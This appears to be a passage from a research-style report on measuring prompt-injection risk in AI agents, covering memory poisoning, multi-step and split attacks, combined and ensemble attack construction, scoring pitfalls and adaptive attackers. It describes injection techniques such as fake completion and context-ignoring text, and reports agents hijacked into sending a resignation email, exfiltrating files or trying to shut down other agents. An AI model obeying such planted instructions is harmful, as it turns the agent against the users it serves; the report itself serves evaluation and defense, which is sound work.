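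*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents starting either on the page that contains the attack or at the beginning of the user's task, where the agent has to find its own way to that page. On 50 of the riskiest cases, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 100% of the time when the agent started on the page with the attack and 50% of the time when it started at the beginning of the task.

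| Test | What the success rate includes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 browser test | Following and completing |
| OpenAI's indirect test with GPT-Red | Following and completing |
| Evtimov and colleagues, lenient rate | Following |
| Evtimov and colleagues, strict rate | Following and completing |
| Liao and colleagues, starting at the attack | Following and completing |
| Liao and colleagues, starting at the task | Reading, following and completing |

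### An invented example

Suppose an agent reads 30 pages during a task, 1% of pages carry an attack, and 3.7% of the attacks it reads succeed. The 1% is made up, while the 3.7% is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in OpenAI's indirect test. Each page then has a 0.037% chance of leading to a hijack, and by the formula for repeated attempts the chance over the whole task is

$$1-(1-0.01 \times 0.037)^{30} \approx 1.1\%.$$

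A chatbot that reads one such page has a risk of about 0.04%. The model is equally robust in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many pages it reads. About three quarters of the 30-page tasks contain no attack, so a user could run many of them without seeing a problem.

The calculation assumes that attacks occur independently across pages. Suppose instead that all 30 pages come from one site, and that 1% of sites carry the same planted text on every page. The agent then reads either 30 copies or none. If each copy has an independent chance of succeeding, the risk of a successful attack is about 0.7%. If the model reacts the same way to every copy, the risk is 0.04%, the same as for a single page. The number of separate sources can therefore matter more than the number of pages.

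### More reading, from more kinds of source

One web page can expose an agent to content from several outside parties. Anthropic lists embedded documents, advertisements and scripts among the places an attack can appear. A long task may also take the agent from web pages to email, files and group chats, and a model that resists attacks well in one of these may resist them poorly in another.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran an agent called OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email and chat, a web browser, local files and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% achieved the attacker's goal, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 18 successful attacks against it. Fifteen of those were in group chats, where every attack worked on every model. The other three were one of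 the 50 email attacks and two of the four attacks through links to code. None of the 100 attacks in local files and online tutorials worked on it.

The group-chat failures happened partly because the harness labeled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user. An agent running Opus 4.6 could have read many poisoned files without harm and then obeyed the first stranger in a group chat. Each model's overall attack success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of sources. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran no repeated trials.

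The position of an attack within a task also matters, mainly because an agent may finish before it reaches a later attack. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks that each needed three tool calls, and tested the attack in the first, second and third tool results. The attack succeeded in 12 tasks from the first position, four from the second and two from the third. For both the second and third positions, the agent finished before reaching the attack in 13 of the 20 tasks. When the agent did reach it, the attack worked in 12 of 18 runs from the first position, four of seven from the second and two of seven from the third. These runs are too few to show whether a late attack is less persuasive. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attack, partly because it called fewer tools.

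Long tasks also fill the model's context with text, and a defense that works on short inputs may fail on long ones. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) hid attacks in papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Attacks on Meta SecAlign 8B, an open model trained to resist injection, had success rates near zero in earlier, shorter tests, but a simple attack asking for a favorable review worked every time on the synthetic papers. Attacks were effective at the beginning, middle and end of documents. The models were mostly small, though, and they read one long document rather than working through many steps.

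*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) suggests that the number of steps itself may matter. Its experiments edited the internal activity of a Qwen model to suppress injected instructions. In one-step runs, about 25% of attacks succeeded whether the edit was made at one layer of the network or a later one. In runs of three or more steps, moving the edit to the later layer raised the attack success rate from 38.6% to 84.1%. Testing a defense only on one-step runs could miss this kind of failure.

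### More actions, and a way to send data out

A planted instruction can only make an agent use the tools it already has. A browser agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files, so Anthropic considers its range of actions a risk separate from the amount it reads. A long task tends to require more permissions at once. An agent planning a business trip might read private email for the dates, open hotel sites written by strangers, and then send messages to colleagues. If one of the hotel sites contained a planted instruction, the agent following it would have both the private data and a way to send it out.

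Liao and colleagues found that agents' success at stealing files depended heavily on the route for sending them out. When planted text told Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use agent to steal local files, the agent tried in 50% of cases on a file-sharing site and 53% on a forum, but never succeeded on either. In a chat app, it tried in 82% of cases and succeeded in 27%. All the other agents they tested also failed to get files out through the file-sharing site and the forum, but sometimes succeeded through the chat app.

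Part of the difference is that sending a message is easier than publishing a file on a forum, which makes the theft easier to complete. Liao and colleagues also suspect that agents trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending data seems more natural in a chat app. Both could make the agent more likely to follow the attack.

### Instructions that stay in context or memory

An attack that needs several steps works only if the agent still has the attacker's instruction at the later steps. In one harness used by Evtimov and colleagues, the model saw only the current page, its address and the user's request, so it lost the instruction once the agent left the poisoned page. They got around this by putting the instruction in the address of the next page. Another harness kept the last ten screenshots and all of the model's own text. Keeping more history helps an agent with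 a long task, but it also means that an instruction planted without this workaround could last longer.

Many agents also keep memory between sessions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one text in a tool result during the first session of a series, then let GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems over 93 series of three to 35 sessions. The table gives percentages, and its last column covers attacks that another model had refined against each memory system.

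| Memory system | Series where the text was stored | Later tasks where the agent retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | Series with at least one such task | The same, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 66.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
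| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 39.8 |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. Graphiti stored the attack but often retrieved only facts that omitted it.

A test that ended after the first session would have been misleading about the refined attacks. With Mem0, refining the attack cut its immediate success rate from 21.0% to 9.7%, while the share of series in which it worked later rose from 14.5% to 39.8%. The planted instruction can also spread, because when an agent acts on it, the memory system may record that action too. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records make the instruction look like an established practice.

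The effect usually fades over time. In series of up to 60 sessions that mixed different kinds of work, the rate at which agents acted on the text fell with every system except Letta, where it stayed at about 15%. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with around 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the highest rate was 5.3% of later tasks, and Letta's fell to zero. Even then, the attack worked at least once in 45% of series with Memora.

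Models differ widely in how easily they store a false memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to try to plant claims about the user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain address. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions. In tests of the full attack, from storing the memory to acting on it in a later session, up to 66% of the agent cases succeeded.

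Storing a preference looks harmless, so a safeguard that checks outgoing actions may have nothing suspicious to block until much later. By then, the document that contained the instruction is gone, and the instruction looks like something the user once said. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defenses against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks.

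An attacker may be able to change an instruction after planting it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts a case, documented by Shapira and colleagues, in which an outsider persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with them. The agent's memory file linked to the document, which the outsider could still edit. The outsider later added "holidays" that called for certain behavior, and the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorized emails.

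### Attacks split across steps

A request to email a stranger stands out if the user only asked for a new calendar entry. An attacker can make it less conspicuous by adding an intermediate step, such as searching the inbox for details of the meeting, which gives the agent an apparent reason to send the email. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built attacks of this kind and compared them with a single planted message that told the agent to put the attacker's task first.

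| Model | Single message | Attack over several steps | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

GPT-5.1 shows the largest relative change, with a success rate ten times as high for the longer attack as for the single message. Splitting the attack can't explain the whole increase, because the longer attack also adapted to the agent's responses and the single message was a well-known older attack. Success against GPT-4o rose to about 80% as the attacker's limit increased to five turns, but each extra turn gave the attacker another chance as well as another piece of the plan. Jiang and colleagues found that extra rounds of optimization added less than extra turns did. Both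 kinds of attack had a 0% success rate against Claude, which shows that a model can resist both.

The pieces of an attack can be subtler than instructions. In another of their attacks, product descriptions gradually pushed a shopping agent toward a particular brand and away from the cheap items the user wanted. This worked 73.7% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 5.3% on Claude.

Jiang and colleagues also tested malicious users who gave an agent one harmless-looking tool call at a time. Claude completed the full harmful task in 73.3% of these cases, compared with 27.2% when the user tried to persuade it to do the whole task. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the attacker had up to 20 turns for the step-by-step method and seven for persuasion. Still, it supports the idea that agents can do harm through steps that each look innocent, at least when nobody states the goal at the start.

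When several agents work on the same task, an attack can also spread from one to another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks passed in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. A filter that scans only input from outside the system does not check those messages.

### Less human review of each step

In chat, a person normally reads each reply before acting on it. People give an agent a 50-step job partly to avoid watching every step. Liao and colleagues estimated the effect of user review by testing Operator, OpenAI's early browser agent, which asked the user to confirm important actions and warned of possible injections. Attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time if the user stopped the agent at every relevant warning, and 30.9% of the time if the user approved everything. For a user who approved about half of these requests, the rate would probably be near 19%.

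Reviewing only the risky steps can still help. Zhao and colleagues added a filter and a set of rules that sent risky tool calls to a person or blocked them. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped every attack in their test that would otherwise have succeeded. On 123 ordinary tasks, it interrupted nine of 899 tool calls, or about one every 14 tasks. They had written some of the rules for the same kinds of attack they tested, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the defense would stop new kinds. The low interruption rate is encouraging because people are more likely to read warnings they rarely see.

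OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of the company's browser agent to check confirmation requests carefully, stay logged out of sites the task doesn't need, and avoid broad instructions, such as asking the agent to review their email and do whatever is necessary. Liao and colleagues' results support the last piece of advice, since attacks could succeed less often when the user's instructions were more specific.

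### Chances to recover, and failure to finish

Extra steps can also work against the attacker, because agents may fail to finish the attack. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence." They saw agents take a step or two toward the attacker's goal and then return to the user's task. More often, the agents got confused and clicked on the wrong things. OpenAI's o1 started on the attacker's task in 85.7% of cases but finished it in 16.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started in 53.6% and finished in 3.6%.

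A long user task gives attackers more openings, but an attack is less likely to succeed if it also takes many steps. Suppose the attacker's task takes six steps. An agent that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes it about 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it about 74% of the time. If the second agent also has a 10% chance at each step of noticing the attack and stopping, that falls to about 39%. An attacker can avoid much of this risk of failure by choosing a short task, such as deleting a file. In Liao and colleagues' tests, attacks that damaged data succeeded far more often than those that had to find a file, copy it and send it out.

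Their later results show what happened as agents improved. They ran the 50 high-risk cases from the beginning of the user's task and inspected each outcome by hand, so they could tell whether an agent had read the injected instructions, followed them, or completed the attack.

| Agent | Reached the attack | Followed it after reaching it | Completed it after following it | Attacks that succeeded |
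|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 have the same success rate for opposite reasons. The older agent followed nearly every attack it reached, but often got lost or made mistakes. Opus 4.6 reached every attack and completed every one that it followed, but it recognized half of them as malicious and carried on with the user's task. Opus 4.5 had the newer agent's competence without much of its caution, and did worst. (Sonnet 4.5 failed in 60% of cases, but ten of its runs ended abruptly, so its results are harder to divide up.)

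All these percentages are high because the researchers chose cases in which attacks had worked best on earlier agents, so the trend is clearer than the absolute levels. By the time of Opus 4.5, agents were no longer protected on these tasks by being too incompetent to carry out an attack, and their remaining protection was the model's ability to recognize one. Longer attacks were also becoming practical. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker could steer a browser agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

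If agents go from finishing one in five of the attacks they follow to finishing nearly all of them, they must follow only about a fifth as many attacks to keep the risk the same. Some models have improved by more than that. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's indirect test was about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the invented example, Astra's rate would cut the risk of reading 30 pages from 1.1% to about 0.06%. But more capable agents are also given longer tasks, and an agent that read about 530 pages would again face a 1.1% risk.

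## How are combined and ensemble attacks built and scored?

Testers use attack techniques together in three ways. A combined attack puts them in one text, an ensemble runs separate attacks and scores them together, and a search tries techniques and builds new attacks from the results. Their success rates mean different things. A combined attack can do better or worse than its parts, while an ensemble can't do worse than its best member. But an ensemble makes more attempts, so the fair comparison is with a single attack tried equally often.

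### Several techniques in one text

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, built an early and much-used combined attack. They began with four simple ways to add an attacker's task to data that a model is processing, such as a résumé:

- The naive attack adds the attacker's task to the end of the data.
- Escape characters puts a special character, such as a line break, before the task, so that it looks like the start of something new.
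- Context ignoring first tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- Fake completion first supplies a made-up answer to the user's task, so that the model treats that task as finished.

The combined attack uses all of this in a fixed order. Let $x$ be the original data, $c$ a special character, $r$ the fake answer, $i$ the text about ignoring instructions, and $s$ and $d$ the attacker's instruction and data. The model then reads

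$$x \oplus c \oplus r \oplus c \oplus i \oplus s \oplus d,$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text.

The experiments used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, each as both the user's task and the attacker's. The models had no tools. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model did the attacker's task, so poor answers lower it even when the model followed the attacker's instructions.

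| Model | Naive | Escape characters | Context ignoring | Fake completion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 | about 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The combined attack scored 0.05 higher than the best single attack on both models. GPT-4 had little room for a larger gain, since it scored only about 0.76 when the researchers gave it the attacker's tasks directly. Even the naive attack reached about 80% of that limit.

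Combining attack techniques doesn't always raise the success rate. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) reports results for the same techniques against three small open-weight models, with and without a defense that repeats the user's task after the data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Defense | Context ignoring | Escape characters | Fake completion | Combined |
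|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 53.35 | 88.25 | 75.30 | 86.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | Reminder | 9.35 | 49.55 | 7.30 | 21.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 91.10 | 81.70 | 95.25 | 92.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminder | 3.05 | 22.90 | 3.35 | 9.55 |
| Qwen2 7B | None | 95.90 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Qwen2 7B | Reminder | 6.15 | 14.00 | 34.20 | 34.60 |

On both Llama models, one of the single techniques beat the combined attack, by a small margin without the reminder defense and a large one with it. With the reminder on Llama 3, the combined attack succeeded about a fifth of the time, while escape characters alone succeeded half the time, so testing only the combined attack would make the defense look more effective than it is.

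### What later models do

The old combined attack still works on some agents. *PVDetector* (2026) reports that, against one agent, context ignoring succeeded 37.67% of the time, fake completion 94.33% and the two combined 99.00%.

Other fixed texts fail most of the time against newer models. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested the standard template from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for work such as banking and travel booking. The template presents the attacker's task as an important note to deal with first. It succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. Like the 2023 text, the template was written once by a person, and testers reuse it widely.

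Newer combined attacks join several arguments instead of formatting tricks. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as settling a dispute between a buyer and a seller. In one case, the order record allows a refund of $899.99, and the buyer submits evidence meant to raise it to $1,074.99. The buyer can use six kinds of argument, such as demanding the larger sum, citing a false policy, or claiming that the system can't process a smaller refund. The combined text uses several of them at once.

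Across five models, the combined text succeeded 21.8% of the time without a defense. The single arguments succeeded between 12.4% and 21.2% of the time, so the gain over the best of them was 0.6 percentage points, or about three runs out of 450. With each of the seven defenses tested, the combined text came within two points of the best single argument, sometimes above it and sometimes below. The best argument varied by defense; with the repeated reminder, for example, it was a false claim about the current facts. The combined text therefore mainly helps an attacker who doesn't know which argument will succeed.

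### Attacks in several places at once

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "mixed attack", which puts malicious text in the user's request, a tool result and the agent's memory during the same run. An attack counted as successful if the agent used a tool that the attacker had added to its toolkit. The table averages the results over 13 models, the newest from 2024. Every row uses the combined wording from 2023.

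| Where the attack was | Success rate |
|---|---|
| User's request | 78.38% |
| Tool result | 27.98% |
| Memory | 7.65% |
| Request and tool result | 79.06% |
| Request and memory | 83.02% |
| Tool result and memory | 23.75% |
| All three | 84.30% |

The paper compares the mixed attack's 84.30% success rate with 72.68% for attacks in the request alone, a gain of 11.6 points. But the 72.68% is an average over five wordings, some weaker than the combined wording used in the mixed attack. When both use the combined wording, the gain is 5.9 points, so about half of the apparent benefit of mixing came from the wording.

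Adding a second attack can also lower the success rate. Attacks placed in both a tool result and memory succeeded less often than attacks placed in a tool result alone.

On GPT-4o, by contrast, the parts strengthened each other. The attack in the request succeeded 55.5% of the time and memory attacks averaged 10%. If the two were independent, combining them would succeed about 60% of the time, but the actual rate was 88.25%. Zhang and colleagues suggest in one example that attack text in the request makes the poisoned plan easier to find, because the agent searches its memory for plans that resemble the request.

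The combined wording raised the attack success rate in only one of the main channels, the user's request, where it reached 78.38%, compared with 70.52% for the naive wording. In tool results, both wordings succeeded about 28% of the time. A technique that works in chat may therefore add nothing when the same text reaches an agent through a tool.

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an attack with two parts that don't work on their own. One is a key in a piece of the input, and the other is a template planted at one of several cooperating agents. The attack activates only if the system sends the piece with the key to that agent. Almost no attacks should succeed when each part is tested alone, and a filter that checks the parts separately may classify both as harmless. A tester therefore can't calculate the success rate of a combined attack from the rates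 of its parts.

### Several attacks scored together

An ensemble's rate does follow from what its members achieve, if the tester records which cases each one broke. Suppose three attacks each get one attempt at ten cases:

| Attack | Cases broken | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |
| C | 1, 5, 6 | 30% |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |

If $R_i$ is the rate of attack $i$ and $U$ is the rate for the ensemble, or union, then

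$$\max_i R_i \le U \le \min\left(1, \sum_i R_i\right).$$

Here the union could range from 30%, if all three attacks broke the same cases, to 90%, if each broke different cases. If the attacks succeeded independently, the expected union would be $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. The actual union of 60% is less than one case below that, so ten cases are too few to show that the attacks overlap more than they would by chance.

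The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two attacks as the number of cases that both broke divided by the number that at least one broke. A and B share one case out of five, which gives 0.2. A value of 1 would mean that both attacks broke the same cases, so the second added no new ones.

Even very different attacks can have a high overlap, because some cases are easy enough for all of them to break. To see what variety adds, a tester can run attack A three times on every case. If A then breaks 40% of cases, the ensemble's 60% is 20 points more than repetition alone achieved.

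Many testers save money by not running further attacks on a case once one has broken it. The union stays correct, but the individual rates and overlaps become misleading. If the attacks run in the order A, B, C, then B is never tried on case 3 and breaks two of the seven remaining cases. C is tried on only five cases and breaks one. C therefore appears to have a 20% success rate and no overlap with the other attacks, but it would have scored 30% if it had run first.

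AgentDojo's "Max" attack is an ensemble of this kind. According to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), it uses the most effective of four injections for each task, and AgentDojo's creators describe it as adaptive. It added 2.5% to the success rate of the best single injection, which suggests that the four mostly broke the same tasks. The browser-agent study of refusals used the same scoring, counting a task as broken if any of five approaches broke it.

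### The precedent of AutoAttack

Researchers studying image classifiers adopted ensembles earlier, after finding that many published defenses looked strong only because their creators had tested them with weak or badly tuned attacks. An attack on a classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four such attacks in a package called AutoAttack. Three use the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the image, and the fourth searches at random. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. The settings stay the same for every defense, so testers can't tune them badly.

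They ran it on 49 classifiers from recent papers, excluding defenses that use randomness. In all but one case, the classifier labeled fewer attacked images correctly than its original paper had reported. The difference was over ten percentage points for 13 classifiers and over 30 for eight.

One defense had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. Its accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the four attacks individually, and 18.5% under all four together. The classifier was also 79.3% accurate on unchanged images, so the third attack had no effect, and a researcher who used only that attack would have thought the defense perfect.

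The ensemble was at most about two points stronger than the best single attack on each of the 49 classifiers. Its main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which attack would be best. Even the most reliable of the four attacks fell almost 12 points short of the best one on some classifier, and another fell 89 points short.

Croce and Hein used a different rule for randomized classifiers, because the same image can fool the classifier on one run and fail on the next. For each image, they used the attack with the best average result over five runs, instead of counting any single success. Language models usually vary between runs too, so the same precaution makes sense for agents.

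AutoAttack became a standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that used it on more than 120 defenses. The leaderboard also listed the lowest accuracy anyone had found for each defense, because a fixed ensemble can miss an attack designed for one defense. The paper also presents a method for choosing an ensemble's attacks automatically.

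### Searches that try and recombine techniques

In Anthropic's November 2025 browser test, the attacker tried and combined many techniques that the company knew to be effective. With the new safeguards on, 1.4% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic wrote that a rate of around 1% was still a meaningful risk.

Anthropic calls this a "Best-of-N" attacker, but the 1.4% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Each bar in the chart represents about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% is about 30 to 45 successes. Each environment had 100 attempts, so the successes could all have come from one environment or from more than 20.

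For a search, the attempt-level rate also depends on what the attacker does after succeeding. If an attacker with a limit of 100 attempts first finds a working text on the 90th and stops, the rate is 1.1%. If it repeats that text for the last ten attempts and succeeds each time, the rate is 11%. The target's vulnerability and the scenario-level rate are the same in both cases.

Damianakis and Psounis search more systematically. Their program, AutoPI, works through a catalog of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes. For each of the 132, a language model writes an attack for the scenario. The model also diagnoses why attacks failed and revises them accordingly. Each attack starts from one catalog entry, so AutoPI does not deliberately combine techniques.

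Besides the attack success rate, the researchers report coverage, the share of techniques in the catalog that worked at least once. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, AutoPI succeeded in over 70% of scenarios and reached over 90% coverage. None of the three rival attackers exceeded 65% coverage. Some of this advantage could be circular, because the same catalog is used to generate AutoPI's attacks and to score them. To check, the researchers labeled every attacker's successes from the text alone and also measured variety without using the catalog.

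A search with a higher success rate can find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from another system, ASPIRE, in which a search that only refined earlier attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored new attacks had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81. A developer who wants to know what to fix would learn more from the exploring search.

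A broad search can also miss how weak a model is against one technique. Damianakis and Psounis report that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each, but withstood an attacker restricted to faking the markers of a conversation turn in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but apparently didn't use it enough.

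### Equal budgets

An ensemble of five attacks gets five chances at each case. If each attack has a 10% chance of success on every case, independent of the other attempts, the ensemble succeeds on 41% of cases. Running any one of the five attacks five times would give the same result. Comparing the ensemble's 41% with a single attack's 10% would make variety look useful, even though the whole gain came from the extra attempts.

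The same problem affects comparisons between a fixed text and a search. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), an attacker started with a fixed injection and adapted it over up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 browser tasks, while the fixed text alone got one attempt. To separate the effect of adapting from that of extra attempts, one can calculate the highest success rate 64 independent repeats of the fixed text could achieve, which occurs if all tasks are equally vulnerable.

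| Model | Fixed text, one attempt | Upper limit for 64 repeats | Adaptive search, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the search did far better than repeating the fixed text could. The GPT-5.5 limit is based on only five successes, but even if the fixed text's true success rate were twice as high, repeats would reach at most 47%. For Sonnet 5, the extra attempts probably don't account for the whole increase, because vulnerable cases tend to cluster, which keeps repeats well below the limit. They still could, and only a test with 64 repeats of the fixed text would show whether they do.

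Attempts also differ in how much computing they use. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that one attempt by AutoPI takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for the other three attackers, two of which need training first. Their main comparison therefore gives every attacker the same total computing. In that comparison, a version of AutoPI that only refined AgentDojo's template came second of the four attackers on Qwen3.6-35B. In a separate test without equal budgets, they report that AutoPI's success rate on Haiku 5.5 was 20% to 50% higher, in relative terms, than those of the other attackers.

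Comparing attacks using equal amounts of computing is fair for someone choosing a testing tool. It's less relevant to a company worried about malicious email, because an attacker can prepare texts easily but has to get each one in front of the agent. For that company, it's better to compare attacks using the same number of attempts that reach the target.

### Choosing the best attack afterwards

A tester who tries several attacks and reports only the most successful one will usually overstate its success rate. Suppose five attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and the tester runs each of them once on 50 cases. The best of the five will score about 15% on average, purely by chance. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the attack on one set of cases and measuring it on another.

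Choosing the best attack separately for each case, as AgentDojo's Max does, inflates the rate in a different way. The resulting rate is accurate for an attacker who can try all four injections on every task. An attacker with one attempt has to choose before seeing what works, so the relevant rate is that of the best single injection on new cases.

### Correcting for judge errors

An ensemble, like repeated attempts, gives the judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. If the judge does this for 2% of failed attacks, and its errors are independent, then with five attacks it will report at least one success in $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%, of the cases where all five failed.

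If $f$ is this error rate, $m$ is the number of attacks and $U_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed union, a corrected estimate is

$$U = 1-\frac{1-U_{\text{obs}}}{(1-f)^m}.$$

An observed union of 30% over five attacks, with $f$ at 2%, becomes about 23% after correction. The formula assumes that the judge never misses a successful attack. It overcorrects if the judge wrongly flags the same few cases across attacks, because the union counts each case only once.

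A judge can be accurate enough for average rates but not for a union. In a study of refund disputes and similar tasks by Zhang and colleagues, people agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of the judgments they checked. That is good enough for the averages reported, but the researchers ran about 15 single-argument attacks per case. If all the disagreements were false successes and occurred independently, a union over those attacks would count about a third of the unbroken cases as broken. The real error would probably be much smaller, because disagreements can go both ways and some concerned the user's task. Reading the transcripts of apparent successes is a safer fix than the formula, and a reviewer can stop at the first real success in each case.

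### What to report

A useful report on an ensemble gives each attack's success rate on all the cases, the rate for the union, the number of attempts per case and the overlap between attacks. It also gives the best single attack's success rate with the same number of attempts. In the ten-case example, these figures would be 30% for each attack, 60% for the union with three attempts per case, one shared case per pair, and 40% for attack A run three times. A useful report on a combined attack gives the success rate of each part alone, with the same wording and in the same place. For a search, readers need to know the success rate at several budgets and whether the attacker stopped after its first success.

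Damianakis and Psounis come close to this for agents. They define success by the number of attempts, compare attackers with equal budgets, and report how much the techniques in different successful attacks overlap. This overlap shows whether an attacker keeps using the same techniques, not whether two attacks break the same cases. By default, AutoPI stops at the first success in each scenario, so it can't show how many other techniques would have worked. It can be set to continue until the budget runs out. This uses more of the budget but would let a developer check whether fixing one weakness leaves the scenario open to another.

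## What changes when the attacker learns from the target?

An attacker who can study a model and revise the attack succeeds far more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest. In a US government test published in January 2025, attacks written for one Claude model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Later that year, researchers broke 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. OpenAI now trains an attacker of this kind and uses its attacks to train new models. Those models have become much better at resisting that attacker, but there is less evidence about how well they resist others.

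### Fixed tests that became too easy

OpenAI long relied on two fixed sets of known attacks, one for connectors and a stronger one for search and function calling. The table, from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
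| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 91.0 |

In September 2026, OpenAI retired both tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. The connector test had reached that point much earlier, but models still had some room to improve on the other test in July.

A model can get a perfect score on a fixed test and still be vulnerable to other attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every connector attack in one such test, but GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, could still reliably break it. Fixed tests contain attacks that fooled earlier models, and developers have had time to train against similar ones, while a real attacker can try different ones.

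### New attacks for one model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured how much a fixed set of attacks can underestimate an agent's vulnerability. It used AgentDojo to test agents running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model using a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tried the attacks on tasks they had set aside. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

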